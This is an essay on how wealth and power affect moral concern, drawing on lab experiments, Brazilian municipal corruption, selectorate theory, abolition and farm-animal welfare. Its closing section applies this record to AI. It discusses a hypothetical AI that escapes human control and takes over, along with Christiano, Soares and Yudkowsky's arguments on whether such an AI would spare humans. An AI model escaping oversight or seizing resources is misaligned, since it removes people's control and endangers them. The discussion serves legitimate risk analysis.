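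Schaerer and colleagues ran two experiments that included people with equal power. Powerful and powerless people were equally inclined to objectify others, or value them for their usefulness. The researchers suggest that inequality itself encourages this, because people in unequal relationships think more about what they can get from each other. If so, giving one person power over another could narrow the concerns of both.

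### Failed replications and the dispute over recall

Experiments in which people recall having power have had mixed results. Burgmer and Englich (2012) reported that recalling power greatly improved people's golf putting and darts. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tried to reproduce the effect with 603 participants in all. They found a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, compared with more than 0.7 in the original experiments, and could not rule out that recalling power had no effect.

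Much of the research on corruption uses the same method as these golf experiments. In the first replication, the students wrote about clearly powerful moments but did not report feeling significantly more in charge during them than the control group did during theirs. In the second, they did report this difference. The method may therefore sometimes fail at the writing stage, before the golf begins.

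Lammers and three other psychologists defended the recall method in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017). They argued that it works when the memory comes easily, because someone who struggles to remember having power may conclude that he isn't powerful. In one experiment, 100 Americans recalled having power or being powerless, then judged whether they could break the speed limit when late, a question taken from the hypocrisy paper. Overall, the two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. Among people who found remembering easy, those who recalled power were more willing to speed than those who recalled powerlessness. Among people who found it hard, the difference tended the other way.

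This explanation could account for some failed replications, but it makes the original claim much narrower. The researchers asked how easy the memory had been to recall only after people had answered the question about speeding, so ease may reflect some other difference between participants. In another experiment they varied ease directly by asking for either two memories or eight, but that experiment measured confidence, not moral behaviour.

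A separate dispute bears on the approach theory. In 2019, Mayiwar and Lai repeated an experiment on power over other people and power over one's own life. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the results largely supported theirs. But they accepted that recalling power had not made people more eager to pursue rewards than people in a control group, and attributed this to a change in the instructions. They also blamed an unreliable measure for weaker results on stereotyping. Both explanations are possible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results, so the explanations still need testing in new experiments.

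The evidence from recall is therefore too unreliable to support strong claims about corruption. Experiments with real payments are more convincing, because leaders who take money from their followers have actually done some harm. But there are fewer of them, and the two that used the same payments gave conflicting results on whether having more followers makes leaders more selfish.

### From minutes to years

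Assigning power at random gives these experiments a great advantage, because a selection effect can't explain the average difference between groups. But the power involved is very weak. In Giurge's experiment, the most selfish leader took home €18.50. The bosses in Mead's experiment rated their feeling of power at 63 out of 100, against 55 for people with equal control. Most participants in this research are students, and those in the five hypocrisy experiments were about three quarters women and around 20 years old on average.

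Real power could corrupt people more than these experiments suggest. A president has years to get used to deference and to replace advisers who object. Small abuses can also become habits, as the repeated decisions in Bendahan's study suggest.

But real power could also corrupt people less, because leaders outside the laboratory usually face voters, auditors or colleagues whom they will see again. Giurge and colleagues excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that these leaders might have worked out who their followers were. When the researchers included them, the effect of having more options was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can identify the people they would harm. The change also shows how much the result depends on a few participants.

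A short experiment can show how quickly people's stated principles adapt to power, but not whether power changes what they value in the long run. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* describes a 2012 study by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval, who asked people what would be fair in three bargaining games. A week later, the same people played the games for money and then answered the question again. Those in a strong position changed their idea of fairness to favour themselves, and those in a weak position went along with it. People who had behaved more selfishly and had more bargaining power changed their principles most. Participants may go back to their old principles the next day, but someone who holds power for years has a reason to keep the new ones.

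## Politicians and governments that gain power or revenue

Elected politicians hold real power for years, so their conduct is better evidence than that of people who lead a group for a few minutes in a laboratory. But selection effects make it hard to learn much from comparing politicians with ordinary citizens. Close elections help solve this problem. If one candidate gets 5,010 votes and another gets 4,990, a rainstorm on polling day could have reversed the result. Across many such races, narrow winners and narrow losers should be similar on average, so later differences between them should come from holding office.

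Researchers have to choose what margin counts as close. *Malnutrition and female political representation in India* uses races with a margin under 3.5 percent of the vote. A lower limit would make the candidates more comparable but leave fewer elections to study. Researchers also can't use close races to learn how power affects politicians with safe seats, who have less reason to please voters than those who won narrowly.

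Revenue shocks work in a similar way. A mayor's honesty may affect how many grants the town attracts, but not where offshore oil lies.

### Does office change politicians?

Enemark and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election. The politicians played games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. Holding office made politicians reciprocate more.

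Returning favours is different from caring about more people. Enemark and colleagues point out that reciprocity underlies bribery as well as help for constituents and deals between legislators. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had political leaders and citizens in northern Mozambique play a game that allowed bribes. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had seen taking community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favour. A politician who learns to reciprocate may therefore serve more people than before, but mainly people with something to offer.

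Personal contact also affects how generous politicians are. In experiments described in *Politicians Institutional Incentives And Citizen Welfare* (2024), politicians who divided money anonymously gave away about 8 percent, and other citizens gave about 4 percent. When contact was personal but choices were still hard for others to see, politicians gave about 50 percent and other citizens about 31 percent. When choices were also easy to see, other citizens were more generous than politicians. These experiments did not compare narrow winners with narrow losers, so the differences between politicians and other citizens may have existed before the politicians took office.

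Holding office doesn't always make politicians much richer. Bastos cites a study that put the financial value of winning an Italian mayoral election at 35,000 euros over 15 years, or about 2,300 euros a year. Where the gain is that small, studies of officeholders mostly measure the effect of power rather than wealth.

### Larger budgets in Brazilian towns

Brazil's federal government gives towns more money when their populations pass certain thresholds. One threshold is 10,189, so a town of 10,200 people should get more than a town of 10,100 in the same state, although the two are otherwise much alike. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, used seven of these thresholds to study towns with up to about 50,000 people. They measured corruption using reports by federal auditors, who chose towns by public lottery.

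| Outcome | Effect of 10% larger transfers | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any corruption, broadly defined | +4.7 percentage points | about +6% |
| Severe violations | +7.3 percentage points | about +16% |
| Challengers with a college degree | −2.7 percentage points | about −6% |
| Incumbent wins re-election | +4 percentage points | about +7% |

Some towns received amounts that didn't match their population, perhaps because someone had manipulated the figures. The researchers therefore compared towns by official population estimates that they had checked for manipulation. They also rejected the explanation that larger budgets simply gave auditors more to find.

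Their explanation doesn't require anyone's values to change. Voters can see the services a mayor provides but not how much he steals, so they judge his competence by the services. Stealing $100,000 from a $1 million budget cuts services by 10 percent and makes him look 10 percent less competent, while stealing the same amount from a $2 million budget makes him look only 5 percent less competent. He therefore loses fewer votes per stolen dollar when the budget is larger. Voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above the thresholds, which supports this explanation.

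The money also affected who ran for office. Brollo and colleagues assume that well-educated people lose more if auditors catch them stealing, so a larger budget makes office more attractive to less-educated candidates. A mayor who faces weaker challengers can then steal more and still win re-election. As this predicts, larger transfers increased corruption more where challengers were less educated. But education is a crude measure of a candidate's quality and weak evidence of whose interests they care about.

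Residents can get more even when corruption increases. Brollo and colleagues cite Stephan Litschig's finding that larger transfers in the 1980s increased spending on public schools and improved literacy. Suppose a mayor used to steal $50,000 from a budget of $1 million and now steals $100,000 from a budget of $1.1 million. The share he steals has risen from 5 to about 9 percent, but residents get $1 million instead of $950,000.

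### Oil money that residents hardly saw

Brazilian residents gained less from oil. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards*, Caselli and Michaels (2009) compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil, and whose local governments receive royalties from it, with 156 areas that had no oil. In 1970, before most of the offshore discoveries, the two groups looked similar after adjustment for geography. By 2000, royalties made up about 30 percent of municipal revenue in the 25 municipalities with the most oil per person.

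Local governments with oil reported spending much more on housing, education, health, transport and payments to households. But in surveys and administrative records, Caselli and Michaels found small improvements in some services, no change in others and slight declines in a few, and household income barely rose. They call the gap between reported spending and actual benefits "missing money".

They suspect theft, though their evidence is circumstantial. In a summary for the magazine CentrePiece (2009), they report that oil revenue was associated with larger houses for municipal workers but not for other residents. News reports linking mayors to alleged corruption were also more common where oil output was very high. Many residents of the largest oil-producing municipality didn't know the size of the windfall, which would have made it hard to hold their mayor to account. Less money seemed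 to go missing from other kinds of revenue.

Monteiro and Ferraz (2010) found that oil royalties greatly increased the number of municipal employees but did not significantly improve education or the supply of health care. Incumbents had a large advantage in the first election after the oil boom, but it later disappeared. Voters may have needed time to learn how much money had come in, or how little of it had reached them.

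Baragwanath gives the example of Presidente Kennedy, a small coastal municipality that received more royalties than any other in its state between 2005 and 2018. Its economic output per person became the highest in Brazil, yet only 38 percent of its residents had clean water.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow offer a more general explanation in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their selectorate theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power. To do so, they must keep the support of a winning coalition, which might be a few generals or about half the voters. They can give its members private goods, such as cash, jobs and contracts, or supply public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Private goods cost more as the coalition grows, while public goods cost roughly the same.

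Suppose the ruler of a country of one million people has $100 million and wants to keep as much of it as possible. Clinics for the whole country would cost $50 million and be worth $200 to each person. He can either build them or pay each of his supporters $200 in cash.

| Supporters needed | Cost of paying them | Cost of clinics | Ruler's choice | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.2 million | $50 million | Cash | $99.8 million |
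| 100,000 | $20 million | $50 million | Cash | $80 million |
| 500,000 | $100 million | $50 million | Clinics | $50 million |

The ruler switches to clinics once he needs more than 250,000 supporters, even though he cares only about himself. If oil doubled his revenue, he would make the same choice in each row and keep the extra $100 million. In the full theory, he would have to share some of it, because a rival could use the oil to make supporters a better offer.

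The price of support also depends on the selectorate, which is everyone with some formal say in choosing the ruler. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000, and a rival promises $20,000 to each member of his future coalition. A supporter who defects has only a 1 in 100 chance of joining that coalition, so the promise is worth about $200 on average, and the ruler only has to pay slightly more to keep him. If the selectorate had 2,000 people, the chance would be one half and the price would rise to about $10,000. A dictator can benefit from giving millions of people a meaningless vote because it makes his supporters easier to replace.

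The theory explains why a windfall may not lead a government to serve more people. A government with oil revenue, for example, depends less on its taxpayers.

### Votes for women and the survival of children

If rulers serve those whose support they need, governments should serve more people when more people can vote. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, tested this prediction on American states, which gave women the vote at different times. Legislators changed their behaviour immediately after suffrage laws passed, and local public health spending rose suddenly, by about 35 percent according to *It’s Susan B. Anthony Day. Here’s how women’s suffrage changed the world*.

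The money paid for workers to go door to door promoting simple precautions such as washing hands and boiling water. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Although the children couldn't vote, their mothers now could, and women seem to have put more weight on child welfare than men did. States that gave women the vote may also have been more open to other reforms, but a gradual shift in opinion would not easily explain such sudden changes.

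Politicians responded partly to what they expected women to do. Women at first voted at much lower rates than men, but in 1921, a year after the national suffrage amendment, Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, a public health law that women's organisations had lobbied for. Morgan-Collins (2018) cites other studies that found spending rose after women gained the vote, especially on maternity and education, but notes that some early gains were later reversed. If male politicians had come to care more about mothers and children for their own sake, those gains should have been more secure.

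### Generous autocracies and neglectful democracies

Some governments have provided for many people without needing their votes, as the Soviet Union did with jobs and medical care. Otto von Bismarck's government introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, although the emperor rather than voters chose the chancellor. Bismarck hoped to draw workers away from the socialists.

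Selectorate theory can partly explain such cases if rulers fear strikes and revolts, because a ruler may then depend on many more people than those who formally keep him in office. But counting these people as part of his coalition makes the theory harder to test, because an analyst can decide whom to count after seeing how generous the government was. Some autocrats may also believe in what they provide.

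Elections can also lead politicians to serve a narrow group. *The clientelism trap in Solomon Islands and Papua New Guinea* describes members of parliament who help their own supporters because voters reward them for it. They often award government contracts to people they have ties with instead of seeking competing bids. They have also increased the constituency funds they can spend largely as they like, even though both governments are short of money. Since voters seldom punish failures in national politics, many members pay little attention to national laws.

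Even a democracy that is accountable to all its voters and serves them well may neglect people who cannot vote in it. When the main donor countries cut foreign aid in 2025, the people who lost clinics or food could not vote those governments out.

### Accountability compared with money and power

Some studies compare politicians who have similar powers but differ in how accountable they are. Brollo and colleagues cite Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, who found less corruption in Brazilian municipalities where the mayor could run for re-election. Mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so those who couldn't run again had usually been in office longer. They may have been more corrupt because they had more practice at stealing as well as less to lose.

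Ofosu (2023) avoids this problem by using random assignment, which determined whether observers watched 30, 50 or 80 percent of a sample of polling stations in each constituency. Ofosu argues that politicians who win closely watched elections serve voters better because they don't expect to be able to rig the next one.

How many people's interests a government serves therefore seems to depend more on its accountability than on how much money or power it has. Larger transfers brought Brazilian towns both better schools and more corruption, and oil money did little for residents, whereas giving American women the vote quickly changed what governments spent money on. But no study directly compares the effect of accountability with that of money or power, and the two are hard to separate because a larger budget can weaken accountability.

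Accountability also does more to change whose interests politicians serve than whose interests they care about.

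## Historical cases: slavery, moral religions and farm animals

Accountability mainly protects those who can reward or punish the people in power. The Africans whom British ships carried to the Caribbean had no say in British politics, and farm animals have no political power anywhere. Their treatment can therefore show whether societies, as they become richer and more powerful, extend their concern to those who can offer little in return.

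A single historical case can show that something is possible, and letters and speeches can help explain why people did it, but one case can't show how often such things happen. Comparisons of many societies over centuries are better for measuring frequency, but they usually rest on a few independent cases and rough estimates of wealth.

The answer can also depend on which country and period a researcher studies. Britain was a rich naval power that dominated the slave trade in the 1790s, but by the 1840s it was hunting slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, chose the British campaign against the slave trade because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They know of no other clear case of such action, so their study can explain how a country came to make such a sacrifice but not what powerful countries usually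 do.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's growing wealth and naval power at first expanded the slave trade. Richer consumers bought more slave-grown sugar, and the navy protected merchant ships and captured sugar islands. In 1713, after a long war, Britain won the right to supply slaves to Spain's American colonies. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported across the Atlantic, and by 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar.

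Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. Britain also spent sixty years pressing other countries to stop trading slaves, through treaties, bribes, naval patrols and, in 1850, a short undeclared war against Brazil. About 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mainly from disease.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that all this cost Britain 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, almost seven times the share that the main donor countries spent on foreign aid in 2025. But the patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 percent. Most of the total was lost business, including 0.55 percent from the slave trade itself and 0.54 percent from exports to the British West Indies. (The items they list add up to 1.95 percent. The difference equals the item for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with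 another.) The total is a fair measure of what Britons were willing to lose, but it overstates their generosity because it includes income they had made by harming others.

The historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Later historians have largely rejected this. In the 35 years after Britain left the slave trade, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

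A change in moral opinion doesn't explain the timing either. Most Britons already thought slavery was wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, but no significant movement opposed it until the 1780s. The movement's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England who came mostly from the growing urban middle class. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters, who persecuted their missionaries, as part of the same corrupt establishment that denied Dissenters equal rights at home. In 1791–92 the movement collected about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of adult men.

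The abolitionists never had a majority, but both main parties had reasons to please them. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters, while the two parties' shares of the national vote usually differed by much less. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting alliances "saintly logrolls". In an ordinary logroll, two groups vote for each other's favourite measures, but here politicians backed the abolitionists' cause and couldn't count on their support for anything else. In 1841 the government fell after abolitionists objected to its proposal to lower duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves.

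Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for them. This fits Kaufmann and Pape's account if voters chose members of parliament partly for their principles. Voters who objected to slavery could hold a British government to account, which the slaves couldn't do themselves.

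Even then, British consumers' demand for sugar undermined the navy's efforts to stop the slave trade. Parliament equalised the sugar duties in 1846, which made slave-grown sugar cheaper in Britain and increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1840s, West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, close to the peak of the 1780s, although Britain had about thirty ships there to stop the trade.

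The abolitionists' concern for Africans also had limits. They saw Africans as children of God but had little respect for their cultures, and wanted to turn them into pious Christians and obedient workers. In the 1880s, some of the West African bases that Britain had acquired for its patrols became useful for colonising the interior.

### Affluence and moral religions

Between about 500 and 300 BCE, traditions that prized self-discipline and often moral conduct, including Buddhism, Daoism and Stoicism, appeared in China, India and the eastern Mediterranean. In *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*, Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015) compared these regions with others, such as Egypt and Mesopotamia, to test whether wealth, population or political organisation best predicted where and when such traditions arose.

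They measured wealth by energy capture, which is all the energy people obtain each day as food, fuel, animal feed and raw materials. They found that these traditions became much more likely once energy capture reached about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day, roughly eight to ten times what a person eats. Their explanation, which resembles Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis, is that people who no longer fear hunger can think about the long term, so teachings about self-control and cooperation appeal to them more.

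In *Does Affluence Lead to Asceticism?*, Turchin welcomes the use of data over time but objects to how the researchers classified the cases. They left out Zoroastrianism, an early monotheistic religion of Persia, and counted Egypt as having had no breakthrough to a moral religion. They also treated each tradition as either present or absent, although its elements may have appeared centuries apart. Turchin adds that the energy estimates for this period are shaky.

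A simplified calculation shows how much the classification of one region can matter. Suppose three of eight regions developed moral religions, and those three were also the richest. If wealth had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 56. Now suppose a fourth, poorer region should also be counted as having developed a moral religion. The chance that at least three of the four would be among the four richest regions is about 1 in 4.

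Religion may also have made societies richer by increasing cooperation, as the biologist Bernard Crespi suggests in Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?* *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* cites a study of nearly 600 societies in which belief in gods who enforce morality was more common where resources were scarce. Today's richest countries are among the least religious. In a commentary quoted in Ancient Origins' *Wealth and Religion Tied through Time*, Banerjee and Bloom suggest that wealth may help moral religions emerge and later help weaken them.

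Even if affluence did encourage these religions, it would not have broadened people's values in every sense. An ascetic gives up goals such as comfort and status, so he may pursue fewer goals than before. His moral circle may still grow, because Turchin notes that the new traditions extended morality from people of the same ethnic group to everyone of the same faith. But Gene Anderson, commenting on Turchin's article, objects that these traditions also moved away from older beliefs that animals and trees deserve respect. It is also hard to know how closely followers lived by what the traditions taught.

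### More meat and fewer cages

People in richer countries eat more meat and raise animals more intensively. South Koreans had about four kilograms of meat each in 1961 and ten times as much by 2000, according to Works in Progress' *Will farm animals always suffer?* (2026). Chicken farming starts to industrialise when average incomes reach around $1,000, and almost all pigs live in warehouses where incomes are above $30,000. Technology made this possible. For example, hens once needed sunlight to make vitamin D, but adding the vitamin to their feed let farmers keep them indoors for life.

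Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) puts the number of land animals slaughtered in 2024 at 87.9 billion, or nearly eleven for every person. The total rose by 1.85 percent in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. These figures don't count fish, and fish farming has grown steeply for decades.

*Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?* (Frank 2008) proposes that harm to animals rises with income and then falls, as some economists believe pollution does. Frank examined farming, laboratories, pets and the fur trade, and found evidence of a turning point on some measures but no improvement on others. In 2013, Michael Morris found little evidence that income improves the treatment of animals, except perhaps pets, according to a Faunalytics summary (2015). Greater equality between people was a better predictor than income.

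The evidence is mixed partly because total harm depends on both how many animals people farm and how they treat each one. If the number doubles, average suffering has to halve to keep the total the same. Germans ate a fifth less meat in 2022 than in 1980, but their average diet required about twenty animals a year instead of ten, because they had switched from pigs and cows to chickens and fish. Kmetkova and Scasny (2022) estimate that the share of animal products in the food supply starts to fall only at an income of about $81,500 per person, which very few countries have reached.

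Hen housing has a much clearer turning point as incomes rise. *Cage-free egg production and real gross domestic product per capita* reports that the cage-free share of commercial egg production falls with income among lower-middle-income countries and rises with it among rich ones. About 45 percent of American hens and 82 percent of British hens now live outside cages. People in Switzerland, Massachusetts and California voted to ban cages. In Sweden, shops and shoppers nearly eliminated them without a ban.

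People seem to care about farm animals whether or not they are rich. In both rich and poor countries, between 70 and 90 percent of people say that farm animals suffer and that their welfare matters. But in European surveys, 72 percent of the richest fifth say they would pay more for better treatment, compared with 42 percent of the poorest fifth. This suggests that money lets people act on a concern they already have, although some who say they would pay more may not do so.

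Even cheap reforms can take decades. In 2021, after a petition with 1.4 million signatures, the European Commission promised to propose a ban on caged farming by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline. On 25 November 2026 an EU court ruled that the Commission should have published a new timetable. *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), from The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, explains that the court did not order a ban.

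FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft that would give existing farms 12 years to convert from cages. The Commission is expected to present it formally on 9 December. About 135 million hens in the EU, or 34.5 percent of the flock, were still in cages in 2025. The reforms would also end the routine killing of male chicks. The Commission estimates that the whole package would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. If farmers passed this on in full, a household that eats 600 eggs a year would pay about €1.80 more.

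### Back to foragers, or on to new values?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that wealth returns people to the values of their foraging ancestors. Foragers lived in small, fairly equal bands and resisted anyone who tried to dominate them. Farming required people to accept hard work, hierarchy, war and strict marriage rules, and societies used religion, shame and the fear of hunger to make them do so. These pressures weaken when people are rich and safe, so people drift back towards equality, leisure, sexual freedom and weaker religion.

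Hanson's account fits the spread of self-expression values in surveys better than it fits these three cases. A growing dislike of domination could explain why a richer Britain turned against slavery, but the most committed abolitionists were devout and feared divine punishment, so they resembled Hanson's farmers more than his foragers. Baumard's study, if correct, also links growing affluence to more self-discipline. Hanson could reply that his theory is about the much greater wealth of the industrial age. But foragers hunted animals and often fought strangers, so a return to their values would not clearly help farm animals or foreigners.

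The historian Ian Morris argues instead, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), that each way of capturing energy favours the values that make it work. Foragers need to share, so they value equality. Large farming societies need people to obey and often to do forced labour, so they accept hierarchy. Societies that burn fossil fuels do best with educated, mobile workers and large markets, so they favour political and gender equality and dislike violence, though they tolerate some inequality of wealth. Competition between societies spreads whichever values suit the economy.

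Morris's theory can explain why slavery lasted for thousands of years in farming societies and lost its legitimacy after industrialisation began. It fits the details less well, because slave labour still produced sugar more cheaply than free labour, and opposing slavery left Britain poorer than it would otherwise have been. Morris could answer that values have to suit an economy as a whole rather than every industry in it, but this makes the theory harder to refute.

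Factory farming fits Morris's account better, since cheap meat is useful to an industrial society and animals can't refuse to work. But the account doesn't explain why some industrial societies then ban cages, which brings them no obvious economic advantage. The religious case is not an independent test of Morris's theory, because he co-wrote Baumard's paper and supplied its energy estimates.

### What differed

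The slave trade and farming show that the same increase in wealth or power can help people both act on wider concern for others and do more harm. The British navy first protected slave ships and later chased them. The wealth that lets people buy cage-free eggs also lets them eat more chickens. Neither Hanson's theory of forager values nor Morris's theory of energy stages can explain such opposite effects within one society at one time.

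One difference was whether people with political influence took up the cause of those who had none. Britain was already rich and powerful when most of its people disapproved of slavery but did nothing about it. Policy changed after abolitionists organised, and the change lasted because they could swing elections. Animal campaigners have won most clearly where voters could decide directly or shops feared losing customers. They are still waiting where they have depended on the European Commission to propose a law.

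How much people must give up to act on their values also matters. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* claims that people are generally lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering when that is the easiest way to get what they want. This fits farming. Cage-free housing adds only one or two cents to the cost of producing an egg, and it has spread much further than any reduction in the number of animals. The claim fits abolition badly, because Britain gave up a cheap source of labour long before machines could replace it on sugar plantations. An organised minority can evidently make a society accept a large sacrifice, but no group has yet done this for chickens.

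Whether most consumers choose kinder products may therefore depend largely on whether those products become cheaper than the alternatives. The only meat grown from animal cells that supermarkets now sell is a Singaporean product that contains 3 percent chicken cells and costs roughly ten times as much as ordinary chicken.

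## Arguments from human wealth and power to AI agents

Some people who study AI risk use the human record to predict how an AI would behave if it escaped human control and became far more powerful than any government. Humans would then be roughly where farm animals are today, at the mercy of agents they can neither reward nor punish. A hopeful argument about that situation goes as follows:

1. An AI that took over would command enormous resources, perhaps the whole output of the Sun and later of other stars.
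2. It would probably have many different preferences, as people do, and not just one.
3. At least one of them would probably favour letting weaker beings, including humans, have what they want.
4. Satisfying that preference would cost a tiny share of the AI's resources.
5. Nothing the AI wanted more would compete for that share.
6. The AI would therefore let humans live well.

Humans are the main evidence that an intelligent mind would have mixed preferences and some concern for the weak. Critics doubt that an AI's concern would take a form humans would welcome, and they suspect that its other preferences would compete with that concern.

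### A millionth or a trillionth

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended part of this argument in a 2023 online exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping existing weak agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth. It seemed to him that Soares and his colleagues were about 90 percent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Christiano found this strange because humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, are by his estimate at least a million times kinder than that.

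Another of his reasons was that kindness on this scale takes so few resources that neither evolution nor training would put much pressure on a mind to lose it. He also argued that the more varied a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is to have a kind one. If a mind had 1,000 unrelated preferences, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be about 63 percent. That chance could be much lower if a single training process shaped all the preferences in the same way.

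Soares replied that there are many ways to "care" about weak agents, which he collectively called "pseudokindness", and that most of them would not go well for humans. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes literally, so that only the most careful wishers survived. It might also have to decide what a baby wants, and whether that includes growing up.

Soares also replied that an agent willing to give others what they want will tend to spend the resources on a similar option it likes better. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. He therefore doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. For example, people who liked having wolves around bred them into dogs, which they liked more.

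Christiano answered that when ordinary people want to help someone, they ask what that person wants and stop if the person hates the help, and that respecting others' preferences often means leaving them alone. Soares thought that beneficiaries could agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start, like a teenager with the power to make permanent commitments. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep humans and alter them instead of killing them. He put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 or more.

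Oliver Habryka, who joined the discussion, doubted that this sort of kindness would survive long reflection. People once tried to please sky gods and stopped when they no longer believed in them. A superintelligent AI might similarly decide that "what existing humans want" is a confused idea. Christiano doesn't expect longer reflection to make humans give up nearly all their kindness, but nobody has been able to test either prediction.

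Christiano still puts the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He attributes less than half of that risk to AI being completely indifferent to humans. AI might also kill people in a war for control, care a little about humans but fail to coordinate with other AIs to protect them, or have other preferences about humans, such as spite.

Another critic pointed out that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but far more on eating them. Caring slightly about others does little to protect them when it conflicts with a stronger desire.

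### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, attacks a simpler argument, that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a hole. The share of sunlight it would lose is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

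πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where r is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send someone $77 merely because he can afford it.

Earth's share of sunlight falls between the two levels of kindness in Christiano's argument.

| Share of resources | Out of $170 billion | Out of the Sun's output |
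|---|---|---|
| One millionth | $170,000 | About 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 | The sunlight that reaches Earth |
| One trillionth | 17 cents | About 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth |

An AI that used a trillionth of the Sun's output for humans could not keep Earth as it is. That is still over 400 times the 800 gigawatts that Yudkowsky calculates human bodies run on, so the AI might keep people alive somewhere that takes less energy. A trillionth of the output of a thousand stars like the Sun would be about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth, but the AI would have to spare Earth before it reached those stars.

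Arnault is an awkward example because he does give money away. One reply to the essay put his lifetime giving at around $100 million, without citing a source. That would be about 0.06 percent of his fortune and more than a million times $77. So when the rich don't help a particular person, it is because they give to causes they have chosen, not because of the share of their wealth it would take. Arnault's causes reportedly include French food kitchens and the rebuilding of Notre-Dame.

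Yudkowsky accepts this. He says the comparison shows only that a powerful agent won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. It therefore doesn't refute Christiano's view that an AI may well have a slight interest in humans.

The replies disagreed about whether humans would be more like a stranger asking Arnault for $77 or a cause he might choose to support. One suggested that he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Humans also already exist and would have built the AI. Another reply pointed out that countless other beings, including earlier AI models, could make similar claims. Humans set aside only small pieces of low-value land for the other primates.

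An AI might also spare humans because it could trade with them. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the time one country needs to make the same hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. But the law doesn't imply that trading with someone is always more profitable than taking their land. After cars arrived, many owners found that a horse's work was worth less than its feed. Emerson's account of power also predicts this, because the stronger party has less reason to look after the weaker party once it no longer needs them.

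### When extra wealth stops helping

Yudkowsky says that in his example Arnault's wealth does very little and "if he wanted to" does almost all the work. A small model shows when this is true. Let one unit of resources be the sunlight that reaches Earth. Suppose an AI has R units, gives h of them to humans and spends the rest on a linear value, one for which every unit counts the same. It maximises

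(R − h) + k ln(1 + h)

where k is the strength of its concern for humans. The first bit of sunlight for humans is worth k per unit, and the same sunlight is worth 1 per unit elsewhere. If k is 1 or less, humans get nothing. If k is larger, they get k − 1 units. With k at 3, they get two units whether the AI controls a thousand units or a trillion. With k at 0.5, they get nothing however rich it becomes.

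Christiano instead pictures a mind as something like an economy of many parts that bargain over what to do. If the parts that care about humans control a trillionth of the AI's resources, humans get that trillionth, and it becomes more valuable as the AI grows. Humans would be much safer under the power of a mind that divides its resources this way than under one that compares every unit it could give them with that unit's best alternative use.

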